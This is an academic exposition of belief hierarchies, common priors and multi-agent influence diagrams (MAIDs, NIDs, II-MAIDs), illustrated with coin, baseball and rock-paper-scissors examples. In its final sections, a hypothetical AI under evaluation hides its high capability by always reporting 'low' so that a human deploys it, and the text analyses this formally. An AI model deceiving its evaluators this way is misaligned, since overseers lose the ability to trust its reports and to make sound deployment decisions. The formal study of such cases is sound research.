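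- **Bob's computer sent nothing.** Either the weather is bad or Ann's first email went astray. Bad weather is more than 99 per cent likely, so Bob stays at home.
- **Ann's computer sent one message.** Either it went astray (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply went astray (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). So it is slightly more likely than not that Bob heard nothing and is staying at home. If Ann goes, she can expect at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51. She stays at home, which can't cost her anything.
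- **Bob's computer sent one message.** It is again slightly more likely that his own message went astray than that Ann's next one did. If his did, then Ann's computer sent just one message and she is at home, so he stays too.

The same step works for any number of confirmations, so even after a hundred, each person still stays at home on a day that both know to be fine. By then their belief hierarchies match, to a great depth, those of people with common knowledge of the good forecast. Mertens and Zamir's finite approximation therefore applies to beliefs and doesn't carry over to behavior. The game is also a counterexample to the earlier suggestion that a formalism with two or three levels may lose little.

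This counterexample is peculiar, though, because the argument depends on players who can follow the induction through a hundred steps and who expect the same of each other. People who reason one or two steps deep would probably set off after a few emails, and they would be better off for it.

### The common prior

Calm Ann and the Bob who turned the coin disagree sharply about which side is up. Yet their disagreement has an innocent explanation, that they started from the same probabilities and then learned different things. A *common prior* is a single distribution π over the states from which every type's belief follows by conditioning. For Ann, the requirement is that every type t_a has positive prior probability and that

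β_a(t_a)(θ, t_b) = π(θ, t_a, t_b) / π(t_a)

for every fact θ and every type t_b of Bob's, and Bob's beliefs must satisfy the matching equation. The example with the scrape has such a prior:

| | Bob left the coin (heads) | Bob turned the coin (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm Ann | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Uneasy Ann | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If Ann is calm, she learns that the state is in the top row, where heads is three times as likely as tails, so her credence in heads is 3/4. The columns give Bob's beliefs in the same way.

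A prior exists here only because the beliefs meet a condition that Mertens and Zamir work out for two players with two types each. The odds implied by the beliefs at each step around the four cells of the table must multiply to 1. Starting in the top left corner, the odds are 3 to 1 for calm Ann, 1 to 1 for the Bob who turned the coin, 1 to 1 for uneasy Ann, and 1 to 3 for the Bob who left it, so the product is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1. If the Bob who turned the coin were instead 3/4 sure that Ann is calm, the product would be 3, and no distribution could produce all four beliefs.

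The original coin story fails more drastically. At the true state t, Ann is certain of h, so the equation gives

π(t) / π(Ann's type) = 0, and therefore π(t) = 0.

But t is the only state in which Bob has turned the coin. The prior probability of Bob's actual type would then also be zero, and calculating his belief from the prior would require dividing 0 by 0. So no common prior exists. Mertens and Zamir use a slightly weaker definition, which lets a prior give zero probability to some types. The modeller can then put all the probability on h, but the true state still gets none. Mertens and Zamir call such a state *inconsistent*.

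They also prove that a player can test from its own beliefs whether the true state is consistent. The player collects the states it considers possible, adds the states that the players in those states consider possible, and repeats this until no new states appear. It then looks for a prior that gives positive probability to every state in the collection. Bob's collection is {t, h}, which has no such prior, so he correctly concludes that the state is inconsistent. Ann's collection is {h}, which trivially has one, so she wrongly concludes that the state is consistent and assigns probability zero to being wrong.

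### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their current credences in some event are common knowledge between them, those credences are equal.

The proof for finitely many states is as follows. Let C be the smallest set that contains the true state and, for each state in C, every state that Ann or Bob can't tell apart from it. Anything that is common knowledge is true at every state in C. Ann's information divides C into cells of states that she can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her credence in the event is p, then her credence is p in every cell. The probability of the event given C is a weighted average of these credences, so it is also p. Bob's information divides C into his own cells, and if it is common knowledge that his credence is q, the same argument shows that the probability of the event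 given C is q. Ann and Bob have the same prior, so p = q.

Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, because they may lack knowledge at a higher level of the hierarchy. In an example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four equally likely numbers, 1 to 4, from a hat. Ann learns whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Ann's credence that it is 1 or 4 is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but Bob does not know that Ann can work out his. As far as he knows, the number could be 3, and then Ann would have to allow that it is 4 and that Bob is certain it is 1 or 4.

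If they tell each other their probabilities, they come to agree. Bob announces 1/3, so everyone learns that the number isn't 4. If Ann had learned earlier that the number was 3 or 4, she would now know it was 3, and her probability would drop to zero. She repeats 1/2, so Bob infers that the number is 1 or 2 and changes his probability to 1/2.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to markets in 1982. Suppose that traders have a common prior, that their current holdings leave no room for mutual gain, and that everyone's willingness to accept some further trade is common belief. Then each trader must be indifferent between making that trade and not trading. An offer to bet reveals what the other side believes, as Bob's offer of the ticket did, and agents who draw every inference from it have no reason to bet.

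### Whether to assume a common prior

Harsanyi assumed a common prior mainly because it makes the problem solvable. With a common prior, a game in which the players don't know the rules is equivalent to one in which they know all the rules, including the odds of an opening lottery, but each sees only part of the lottery's result. One distribution replaces a separate belief for every type, and standard methods apply. In Part III of the same work, Harsanyi (1968) adds that when such a distribution exists, it is essentially unique. Mertens and Zamir point out that the players needn't be told the distribution, since at a consistent state they can compute it from the beliefs they already have.

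Defenders of the common prior also value it for limiting how a modeller can explain disagreement. A modeller who may choose priors freely can explain any disagreement by giving the agents different priors. With a common prior, the modeller must specify what one agent learned that the other did not.

There is an argument from betting as well. If a finite type space has no common prior even under Mertens and Zamir's weaker definition, somebody can always design a bet that every type of every agent expects to win. (The coin story does have a prior of the weaker kind, with all the probability on h, so it allows no such bet.) Take the altered example, in which the Bob who turned the coin is 3/4 sure that Ann is calm, and let Bob pay Ann these amounts (a minus sign means that she pays him):

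| | Bob left the coin | Bob turned the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Calm Ann | 1 | −2 |
| Uneasy Ann | −4 | 5 |

Calm Ann expects to gain 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and uneasy Ann expects 1/2. The Bob who left the coin expects −3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 = 1/4, and the Bob who turned it expects 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 5 = 1/4. Both will sign, and both know that the other wants to, even though one's gain is the other's loss. To a defender of the common prior, this looks like a defect in their beliefs, but it could also be an ordinary difference of opinion of the kind people bet on.

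One argument against assuming a common prior is that, in most situations, Ann and Bob never held the same beliefs at any earlier time. Harsanyi himself calls the random events in his lottery, and the populations from which players come, "hypothetical". The rules of probability also specify how an agent should change its credences but not where it should start, so two agents can start with different credences without breaking any rule. Mertens and Zamir observe that beliefs chosen without regard to the condition on the four odds generally fail to satisfy it.

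Evidence about people's beliefs won't easily settle the matter, because up to any fixed order a common prior excludes very little. Roughly speaking, agents whose priors differ can still look, to that depth, like agents who share one, provided they agree on which states are possible. The coin story fails even this undemanding test, since Ann rules out the true state. So the assumption suits a modeller who wants to isolate the effect of private information, and it is out of place where somebody's false certainty is the thing to be explained. (Games without a common prior have a graphical treatment of their own, which comes later.)

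### When the other agent's model is wrong

A standard type space can include Ann's mistake, as {t, h} does, but it cannot mark it as a mistake. *Capturing Misalignment* (Guarino and Ziegler, 2025) illustrates this with an example about the weather in Paris. Ann is certain that it will rain tomorrow, that Bob is certain of it, that Bob is certain that she is certain of it, and so on. Bob has the corresponding beliefs about dry weather. To represent Ann's hierarchy, the modeller has to include an imaginary type of Bob who is certain of rain. Bob's hierarchy likewise requires an imaginary type of Ann who is certain of dry weather. The resulting type space has two types for each person and does not distinguish the real one from the imaginary one.

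Guarino and Ziegler relax the requirement that a state space be belief-closed, so the modeller lists only the hierarchies that the agents actually have. They call the resulting space *misaligned* if some agent, at some order, gives positive probability to another agent holding a belief which that agent doesn't hold anywhere in the space. Checking this order by order is laborious, but they prove that a state space is misaligned exactly when it is not belief-closed.

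Under this definition, the belief hierarchies elicited in experiments should usually be misaligned. A researcher obtains one hierarchy from each subject, and these hierarchies are aligned only if every subject is certain of every other subject's actual hierarchy.

A space that isn't belief-closed is hard to reason with, so each agent gets its own type space, called an *agent-dependent type structure*. To build the smallest one for Ann, the modeller starts with her real type, adds the types of Bob that she considers possible, then the types of Ann that those types of Bob consider possible, and continues until there are no new types to add. In the coin story, Ann's structure contains her real type and an imaginary Bob who believes heads. Bob's structure contains both of these and his own real type. Standard type spaces correspond to the special case in which everyone's structure is the same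 and contains no imaginary types.

This allows a finer version of the result about trade. Each agent's structure may have its own common prior, and Guarino and Ziegler require these priors to fit a single overall prior by preserving the relative likelihood of any real states they cover. The Milgrom and Stokey conclusion still holds if all the agents have the same structure, imaginary types included, but it can fail if the structures differ. In the Paris example, Ann's structure contains one state and Bob's contains another, and neither is among the real states. The requirement therefore does not constrain their priors, and even a fifty-fifty overall prior satisfies it. Guarino and Ziegler conclude that there is a trade that both will accept, each believing that its acceptance is common belief.

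They don't write that trade out, however, and they state their general theorem only informally. A plain money bet on rain wouldn't work, because although Ann and Bob would both take it, Ann thinks Bob is as certain of rain as she is and would expect him to refuse. The terms would have to look profitable for both parties in Ann's model and for both parties in Bob's, which is impossible if one side simply pays the other according to the weather. The example is stronger evidence that the standard proof fails than that misalignment drives much real trading. *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces* (2025) describes another explanation economists have for speculative trade, in which some traders have never thought of a possibility that affects the payoffs.

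Guarino and Ziegler concede that a modeller could get the same predictions from one large standard type space by discarding the imaginary types at the end. The separate structures also show the reason for the predictions, because they record which types are real and who imagines the others.

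## Influence diagrams that contain another agent's model

A type combines everything private about an agent into one label, so nobody can tell from the label alone whether Ann is uneasy because she heard a scrape, distrusts Bob, or has more at stake than he does. An *influence diagram* represents these separately, in a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what depends on what and what each decision maker observes. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described such diagrams for a single decision maker in 1984, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several decision makers in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003).

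### One graph for everybody

An influence diagram extends a *Bayesian network*, a graph without loops in which each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. An influence diagram divides the variables into chance, decision and utility variables. Arrows into chance and utility variables still represent dependence, but an arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, which means the agent sees that variable's value before choosing.

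A single-agent diagram contains no strategic interaction, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains. In such a diagram, an adversary's move has to be a chance variable with fixed probabilities. In a *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID), the move is a decision that belongs to the adversary.

Take the game in which Ann names a side of the coin and Bob wins if she is wrong. Suppose that turning the coin makes a scrape that Ann hears half the time, and that leaving it alone makes no sound. The MAID has six variables:

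- T is Bob's decision to turn the coin or leave it.
- C is the side that is up, a chance variable with an arrow from T.
- S is whether Ann hears a scrape, a chance variable with an arrow from T.
- N is the side Ann names, a decision with an information link from S.
- U_A and U_B are the utilities, with arrows from C and N. Ann gets 1 if she is right, and Bob gets 1 if she is wrong.

No arrow leads from C to N, because Ann can't see the coin. The diagram gives no probabilities for T and N, since those are for the agents to choose. Bob's policy π_B and Ann's policy π_A supply them, and the MAID then becomes an ordinary Bayesian network:

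Pr(t, c, s, n, u_A, u_B) = π_B(t) · Pr(c | t) · Pr(s | t) · π_A(n | s) · Pr(u_A | c, n) · Pr(u_B | c, n)

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general rule, which has the same form. The rule multiplies together a factor Pr(v | parents of V) for each chance or utility variable and a factor π_D(d | parents of D) for each decision. An agent's expected utility follows from this product.

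A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only their own. At equilibrium in this game, Bob turns the coin with probability 2/3. Ann always says "tails" if she hears a scrape, and says it with probability 1/3 if she doesn't. After a silence, heads and tails are equally likely, so Ann has no reason to prefer either answer. Bob wins with probability 1/3 whether or not he turns the coin.

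The graph also greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A full joint distribution over 20 two-valued variables requires 1,048,575. If no variable has more than three parents, the factors require at most 160 in total.

To find her policy, Ann needs to know the whole diagram, including Bob's utility and the chance of hearing a scrape. She also needs to know that Bob knows it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that a MAID usually comes with the assumption that it describes reality and that this is common knowledge. So Bob's model of Ann is the same diagram he uses himself, looked at from her decision, and the two can differ only in what they have observed. The original coin story doesn't fit, because it never occurs to Ann that Bob might touch the coin. Her own diagram would have no T in it, and a plain MAID has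 room for only one diagram. (Foxabbott and colleagues respond with "incomplete information MAIDs", the subject of the next section.)

### A network of mental models

An earlier solution, the *network of influence diagrams* (NID), is a graph in which each node is a complete MAID (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008, *Networks of Influence Diagrams*). Each node, called a *block*, represents a mental model of the situation.

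Within a block, every decision D has an extra chance variable Mod[β, D] for each agent β who makes a decision in that block, including the owner of D. Its value is the name of the block that β thinks the owner of D uses to make that decision. If D is a decision in the named block, β thinks the owner analyses that block and picks the best action, and if D is a chance variable there, β thinks the owner follows a fixed rule. Whenever Mod[β, D] in block K gives positive probability to another block L, the network has an arrow from K to L labelled with β and D.

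The coin story, with the naming game added, needs two blocks. The top-level block contains Bob's decision to turn the coin, the coin, and Ann's decision. The second block, H, contains no decision by Bob, and its coin is certain to show heads. In the top-level block, Mod[Bob, N] equals H with probability 1. Bob therefore predicts that Ann will say "heads", and he turns the coin.

The real Ann also chooses by block H, so Mod[Ann, N] in the top-level block has to equal H. Gal and Pfeffer therefore attach two strategies to every decision in every block. The *best response* is what the agent should do given the beliefs in that block, and the *actually played* strategy is what the agent will do. At the top level, Ann's best response is "tails", but her actually played strategy is "heads".

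The same device can represent lapses of reason. Suppose that Bob, in another game, expects to give in to social pressure with probability 0.3 and do the popular thing whatever the circumstances. If his best response is to do it with probability 0.2, he will actually do it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and he can account for this in earlier decisions. A lapse differs from a mistake in the second block, since Ann still optimises in H using the wrong facts, whereas Bob under pressure follows a block that contains a fixed rule.

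### A worked example

One of Gal and Pfeffer's examples is about baseball. Ann manages the batting team and can tell a runner to *steal*, which means running for the next base during the pitch. Bob manages the pitching team and can call a *pitch-out*, which makes his team more likely to throw the runner out but leaves him worse off if the runner stays put. Bob believes that the runner is slow, and assigns probability 0.8 to Ann believing that the runner is fast.

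In the top-level block, the runner is slow. Block L is the same except that the runner is fast. Mod[Bob, Steal] in the top-level block equals L with probability 0.8 and the top-level block with probability 0.2. Every other Mod variable points to the block it is in, so Ann in block L takes it for granted that Bob also thinks the runner is fast.

The table gives Ann's expected payoffs when her team is ahead, calculated from the probabilities and payoffs in the paper. The first entry, for example, is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110. Bob's expected payoffs are the negatives of Ann's.

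| | Bob calls a pitch-out | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Slow runner steals | −26 | −4 |
| Fast runner steals | 42 | 72 |
| Runner stays | 10 | 0 |

1. In block L, stealing is better for Ann whatever Bob does, so she steals. Bob calls a pitch-out, since he would rather lose 42 than 72.
2. In the top-level block, stealing is worse for Ann whatever Bob does, so the runner stays.
3. In the top-level block, Bob therefore expects a steal with probability 0.8. A pitch-out is worth 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 to him, and doing without one is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. He calls the pitch-out.

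The top-level block describes the real Ann, who knows that the runner is slow and keeps him where he is, so Bob loses 10. Bob also knew that the runner was slow, but he was mistaken about Ann's opinion of the runner.

Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does *not* call a pitch-out here, but this result and several other equilibria in the paper don't follow from the payoffs they give. These are arithmetic errors in the examples and don't affect the definitions, but they make the printed equilibria an unreliable guide to how the formalism behaves.

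Mod variables are chance variables, so they can depend on other variables in the block. In a committee election, for example, one member may be unsure whether the other two are colluding. If a single collusion variable is a parent of both her Mod variables, she can expect their votes to be correlated.

The arrows between blocks may form loops. In a variant of the baseball example, Bob thinks the runner is slow and models Ann as using block L, in which the runner is fast. In L, Ann models Bob as using the top-level block. Two blocks and two arrows thus represent an endless series of beliefs in which each knows that the other disagrees, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Aumann's theorem rules out such open disagreement for agents with a common prior. With the payoffs in the table, Ann steals in L and Bob calls a pitch-out in the top-level block.

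### Solving the network

Gal and Pfeffer solve a NID by converting it to one large MAID:

1. For each decision in each block, create a decision node for the owner's best response in that block.
2. For each agent in the block, create a chance node for what that agent expects the action to be. Copy everything that happens after the decisions once per agent, because agents with different expectations about the actions also have different expectations about the results.
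3. Let the Mod variables act as switches. If Mod[β, D] points to β's own block, β's expectation copies the owner's action there. If it points to another block, the expectation copies the owner's action from that other block.

In the baseball example, the node for Bob's expectation copies Ann's action in L with probability 0.8 and her action in the top-level block with probability 0.2. An existing MAID algorithm then finds a Nash equilibrium, which gives the modeller both strategies for every decision. The size of the converted MAID is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents.

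A MAID can't contain a loop of arrows. Gal and Pfeffer prove that converting a NID to a MAID never creates one, provided the NID has no loop in which the same agent models itself at every step. A loop between two agents is allowed because in the MAID it becomes the equilibrium condition that each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's.

Every NID is equivalent to some MAID, and the converted MAID yields the right strategies. But a MAID has no place for a mistaken view, because it doesn't mark one node as an event and another as Bob's opinion of that event. Somebody who had only the MAID could not tell whose mental model each part came from.

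NIDs are also as expressive as Harsanyi's games with types. Any such game converts to a NID of proportional size. The reverse conversion that Gal and Pfeffer describe can increase the size exponentially, though they say better conversions may exist. They also object that a type combines different kinds of information, such as a poker player's cards and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. A NID represents the cards with information links and the opinion with blocks, which makes it easier to see why two types act differently.

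Foxabbott and colleagues say that a NID assumes a common prior over types, but Gal and Pfeffer write that NIDs make it natural to relax the assumption and can express agents with no common prior over the state of the world. The baseball example supports Gal and Pfeffer, even for types. If we treat each pair of a block and an agent as a type, the Ann of block L is certain that Bob uses L, so a common prior would have to give probability zero to the combination of that Ann with the top-level Bob. But the top-level Bob gives this combination probability 0.8, so the prior would have to give his own type probability zero too. The coin story failed in the same way. Perhaps Foxabbott and colleagues mean that all the agents who use a block share its probabilities.

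The top-level block in Gal and Pfeffer's network can represent either reality or one agent's view, so the network doesn't need an all-knowing modeller. The blocks soon become unwieldy when decisions span many periods. *Interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, which are among the planning models discussed later, handle such decisions.

### A test on rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third guarantees an expected score of zero against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent, and a good opponent is also trying to predict the player. In the first international competition for rock-paper-scissors programs, those that played this equilibrium strategy finished in the middle. The winning program, Iocaine Powder, modeled several levels at which its opponent might be reasoning.

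Gal and Pfeffer built a NID along these lines. It starts from a predictor, an algorithm that estimates Ann's next move from the history of play. Suppose the prediction is rock:

| Block | Whose move | Reasoning | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Ann | follows the prediction | rock |
| B1 | Bob | thinks Ann uses Automaton | paper |
| A1 | Ann | thinks Bob uses B1 | scissors |
| B2 | Bob | thinks Ann uses A1 | rock |
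| A2 | Ann | thinks Bob uses B2 | paper |

Ann's three blocks cover all three moves in the game. Deeper blocks would only repeat them, so the regress can justifiably end there. In the top-level block, Bob assigns a probability to each of Ann's three blocks. After every round, the program re-estimated these probabilities and the predictor's from the last four rounds, then played Bob's best response.

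The agent played each of the ten best programs from the competition in ten matches of 3,000 rounds. Gal and Pfeffer report that it won every match, including those against programs that tried to double-guess or triple-guess their opponents. It did best against programs that predicted a single next move with certainty and didn't consider that their opponent might be modelling them.

The opponents were not at full strength, however. Iocaine Powder normally switches to the equilibrium strategy when it is losing, but Gal and Pfeffer disabled this to see whether the NID could learn the program's reasoning. They also limited all the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history. The results show that a player built on a NID can beat strong programs under these conditions. But Gal and Pfeffer didn't run a version of their own program without the nested blocks, so the results don't separate the contribution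 of the nested models from that of continual learning.

### Telling a modeller from a mere cause

The modeller who builds a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) or a network of influence diagrams (NID) labels the decisions in advance. When a graph has no such labels, we may want to know whether a given variable is set by an agent with a model of the consequences.

Let A be a weekly investment of up to one dollar and B its payout, at 1.50 dollars for each dollar invested. An investor who understands the payout rule would invest the full dollar every week, but a standing order at a bank could do the same. The records of A and B and the graph, A → B, are the same in both cases.

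If the payout is fixed at 50 cents regardless of the investment, and the investor is told this, she stops investing because she will get the 50 cents anyway. The standing order still pays in a dollar a week. In an ordinary causal graph, fixing an effect from outside never changes its cause, so the investor's reaction shows that her investment, A, depends on something the graph omits, which is the rule connecting A to the payout, B. Her procedure has the form (A → B) → A, which means it takes a function from actions to results and returns an action.

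The test works only if the investor learns of the change in time to adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *pre-policy* interventions, which agents know about before they choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which come too late for them to adapt. After a post-policy intervention, the investor would keep paying in her dollar, just as the standing order would. The change must also affect which action is best. If the payout rose to two dollars for each dollar invested, neither the investor nor the standing order would act differently.

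A *mechanised* graph includes the missing rule. Each ordinary variable V gets a second variable Ṽ, its *mechanism*, which fixes how V depends on its parents. In the example, B̃ is the payout rule and Ã is the investment policy. There is an arrow from B̃ to Ã in the investor's graph but not in the standing order's. Hammond and colleagues introduced this version of causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Kenton and colleagues use a variant without labelled decisions to search for agents.

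Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to find out, it switches to the left. The switch shows that the mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the mechanised graph from such experiments, and another that uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

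A system can pass the test without containing a model. The mouse, for example, could learn by trial and error to go left without representing the ice or the cheese. The model may also be outside the system. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The arrow between mechanisms shows that a policy responds to the facts, but not what stores those facts or in what form.

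### Who needs a model of whom

With several agents, a mechanised graph also shows when one agent's best policy depends on another's. A variable's mechanism is *strategically relevant* to a decision if changing it can change the best policy for that decision. Fox and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi that decides whether to offer a passenger a discount, based on whether it has met its quota of journeys. The passenger sees the price and accepts or refuses. The mechanised graph has an arrow from the passenger's policy to the taxi's but none the other way. The taxi must predict how she will respond to each price, but she can decide using only the price and her own preferences, because the taxi's reasons for setting that price don't affect what she should do.

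In other games the dependence runs both ways. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, draw the graph for two people who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or to a football match. Each policy has an arrow to the other. This loop is allowed among mechanisms, and it has three solutions, one for each equilibrium: both choose opera, both choose football, or each randomises, favouring the event they prefer. There is no arrow from the second player's payoffs to the first player's policy, because the first has no reason to consider those payoffs if the second player's policy stays fixed. The graph therefore represents the other person to each player only as a policy, without beliefs or desires.

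Jørgensen and colleagues define a *first mover* as an agent that chooses on the assumption that the others will adapt. They give it an explicit *belief model*, which lists the variables it believes other agents control and the utility function it believes each of those agents has. The first mover considers every combination of policies in which the agents in its belief model respond optimally and everything else stays fixed, then chooses its part of the best combination.

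Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the effect with two agents who share a utility function. Both get 1 if both choose 0, both get 2 if both choose 1, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If each responds to the other's policy, they can get stuck choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A first mover with a correct belief model chooses 1, expecting the other to follow. If both are first movers, both choose 1, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that an outsider can then treat the pair as a single agent.

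The first agent's belief model can be wrong. If the first agent leaves the second off its list and treats it as a fixed part of the environment that always chooses 0, the first agent chooses 0 too. It could also assign the second agent the wrong utility function. But the definition can't describe a mistake about anything that isn't an agent, because the first agent uses the true mechanisms of those variables. The list also contains utilities but no beliefs. The agents on it only respond to the policies they face, so the first agent can't represent another agent as having its own belief model, let alone a mistaken one.

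## Influence diagrams for agents who disagree about the game

In an *incomplete information MAID* (II-MAID), Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own diagram and beliefs about which diagrams the others have, so agents can disagree about who moves, who sees what and what everyone wants, as well as about probabilities.

### A diagram with beliefs attached

The basic unit is a *subjective MAID*, which consists of a MAID and one probability distribution for each agent in it:

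S = (M, P₁, ..., Pₙ)

M describes the game, and Pᵢ gives agent i's beliefs when S is the true description. Pᵢ is a distribution over subjective MAIDs, which contain such distributions in turn, so it covers beliefs of every order, as a Harsanyi type does. This circularity causes no trouble because the modeller lists the subjective MAIDs and each distribution assigns probabilities to entries on that list.

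A full II-MAID consists of the agents, the list, and one entry on the list marked S*, the *objective model*, which contains the real game and the agents' real beliefs. (A footnote in the paper allows S* to stand for the modeller's own opinion instead.) Foxabbott and colleagues also impose the coherence condition, which in this notation is:

Pᵢ^S({S′ : Pᵢ^S′ = Pᵢ^S}) = 1

An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of S*.

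### The evaluation game

The paper's running example is a hypothetical test of an AI system. The AI has low capability with probability 0.9 and high capability with probability 0.1. It knows its own capability and reports "low" or "high", truthfully or not. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The human wants to find out whether the AI is honest, but the AI thinks she is checking whether it is dangerously capable.

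| | Honesty test (the real game) | Capability test (the AI's version) |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | the capability and the report | the report only |
| Her payoff if she deploys | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Her payoff if she doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's payoff | 1 if she deploys it, −1 if not | the same |

The human is right about everything, including the AI's mistake. The AI takes it for granted that both of them are playing the capability test. Two subjective MAIDs express all of this:

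- S_H contains the honesty test. In it, the human is certain of S_H and the AI is certain of S_A.
- S_A contains the capability test. In it, both are certain of S_A.

The objective model is S_H, so we start there to find out what the human believes that the AI believes about her. The human's belief leads back to S_H, the AI's belief there leads to S_A, and the human's belief there leads to S_A again. So she believes that the AI believes that she is running a capability test. The chain can continue indefinitely without a third entry. The four arrows are the same as in the coin story, with the human in Bob's place and the AI in Ann's, except that each world now contains a whole game.

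The coin story's difficulty with common priors also arises here, since no common prior can give S_H a positive probability. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that their version of the common prior condition fails. But the equation they print has a solution, which puts all the probability on S_A, as Mertens and Zamir's weaker definition allowed.

Now suppose that the AI always reports "low". In the capability test, this report tells the human nothing, so she still gives high capability a probability of 0.1. Deploying is worth

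0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

to her, against 0 for not deploying. She deploys every time, and the AI can't do better than that. If she also refuses to deploy after a "high" report, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the capability test.

In the real game, the human also sees the capability. She deploys the AI when it truthfully reports low capability, which happens 90 per cent of the time, and rejects it when it hides high capability. The AI expected a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The human gets 0.9. If the AI had been honest, each would have got 1.

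Neither diagram alone predicts this. In the honesty test, an AI that knew the human's policy would tell the truth, and in the capability test, the human could not have caught the lie.

### One policy for several games

An agent may have to act without knowing which game it is in. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore define an *information set* as a pair of what the agent sees when it decides and the actions available to it. If decisions in two different MAIDs have the same pair, they belong to the same information set, and the agent must use the same policy for both. The AI has two information sets, one for each level of capability, and both occur in both tests. The human has four in the honesty test, one for each combination of capability and report. In the capability test she has two others, because she sees only the report.

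A less certain AI might assign probability q to the honesty test and 1 − q to the capability test, in which it expects the human to deploy only after a "low" report. If its capability is low, reporting "low" is best in both tests. If its capability is high, reporting "low" yields 1 in the capability test and −1 in the honesty test, so its expected utility is 1 − 2q, compared with 2q − 1 for reporting "high". The AI therefore tells the truth when q > 1/2.

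An information set is *encounterable* in a subjective MAID if some decision in that MAID has the same possible observations and the same actions. When an agent is at an information set, only the games in which it could encounter that set matter to its choice. The policy must also specify an action at information sets the agent considers impossible. Otherwise, an agent that gave the true game probability zero could reach an information set where its policy specifies no action.

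Agent i's *subjective expected utility* from a set of policies π is

EUᵢ(π) = Σ_S Pᵢ(S) · E_S[Uᵢ | π]

where Pᵢ is the belief it really has, as recorded in S*. It works out its average payoff in each game it considers possible and weights the results by its confidence in each game. Nash equilibrium works as in a plain MAID, except that each agent maximises this sum.

### Translation into game trees

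Foxabbott and colleagues show that such equilibria exist by translating II-MAIDs into *extensive-form games*, which are trees that list the moves in order, with a branch for every choice or chance event. The incomplete-information version, adapted from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, has a set of trees and a set of states of the world, and each state fixes one tree and a type for each player. They prove that any II-MAID can be converted into a game of this kind, and back, without changing any agent's subjective expected utility.

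The theorem covers the *interim* stage, when the players already know their types. Without a common prior, there is no agreed lottery at an earlier stage that could have assigned those types. *Bayesian equilibrium* requires a best response in every state of the world, including ones that aren't real. Foxabbott and colleagues place this equilibrium concept at the earlier stage, so it doesn't carry over to II-MAIDs.

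A Nash equilibrium still exists if the list of subjective MAIDs is finite, every variable has finitely many values, and agents remember everything they have seen and done. The possible policies then form a closed and convex set on which expected utility varies continuously, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of policies that are best responses to one another.

However, the two formalisms match less closely than the theorem suggests. In the game trees, a player's strategy can depend on its type, so an imaginary Ann can act differently from the real one. An II-MAID policy depends only on what the agent sees and can do. Suppose Ann saw Bob turn the coin, but Bob is certain that she didn't and that she still believes heads. If the modeller puts what Ann saw into her beliefs instead of adding a variable for it, the real Ann and the Ann whom Bob imagines share an information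 set, so they must follow the same policy. The real Ann says "tails", so under the expected utility formula Bob expects "tails" too, regardless of what he thinks she believes.

The proof doesn't account for this because it pairs the II-MAID's information sets only with those of the players' real types. The problem doesn't arise in the evaluation game, because the imaginary human sees less than the real one and the imaginary AI has the same beliefs as the real one.

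### Objections to Nash equilibrium without a common prior

Even where the translation works, Foxabbott and colleagues doubt that Nash equilibrium is the right prediction. In one Nash equilibrium, the AI always reports "low". The human deploys only if the report is true in the honesty test, and ignores the report and tosses a coin in the capability test. The real human is certain that she is in the honesty test, so nothing she would do in the capability test affects her expected utility. The AI expects a coin toss whatever it reports, so it can't gain by changing its policy.

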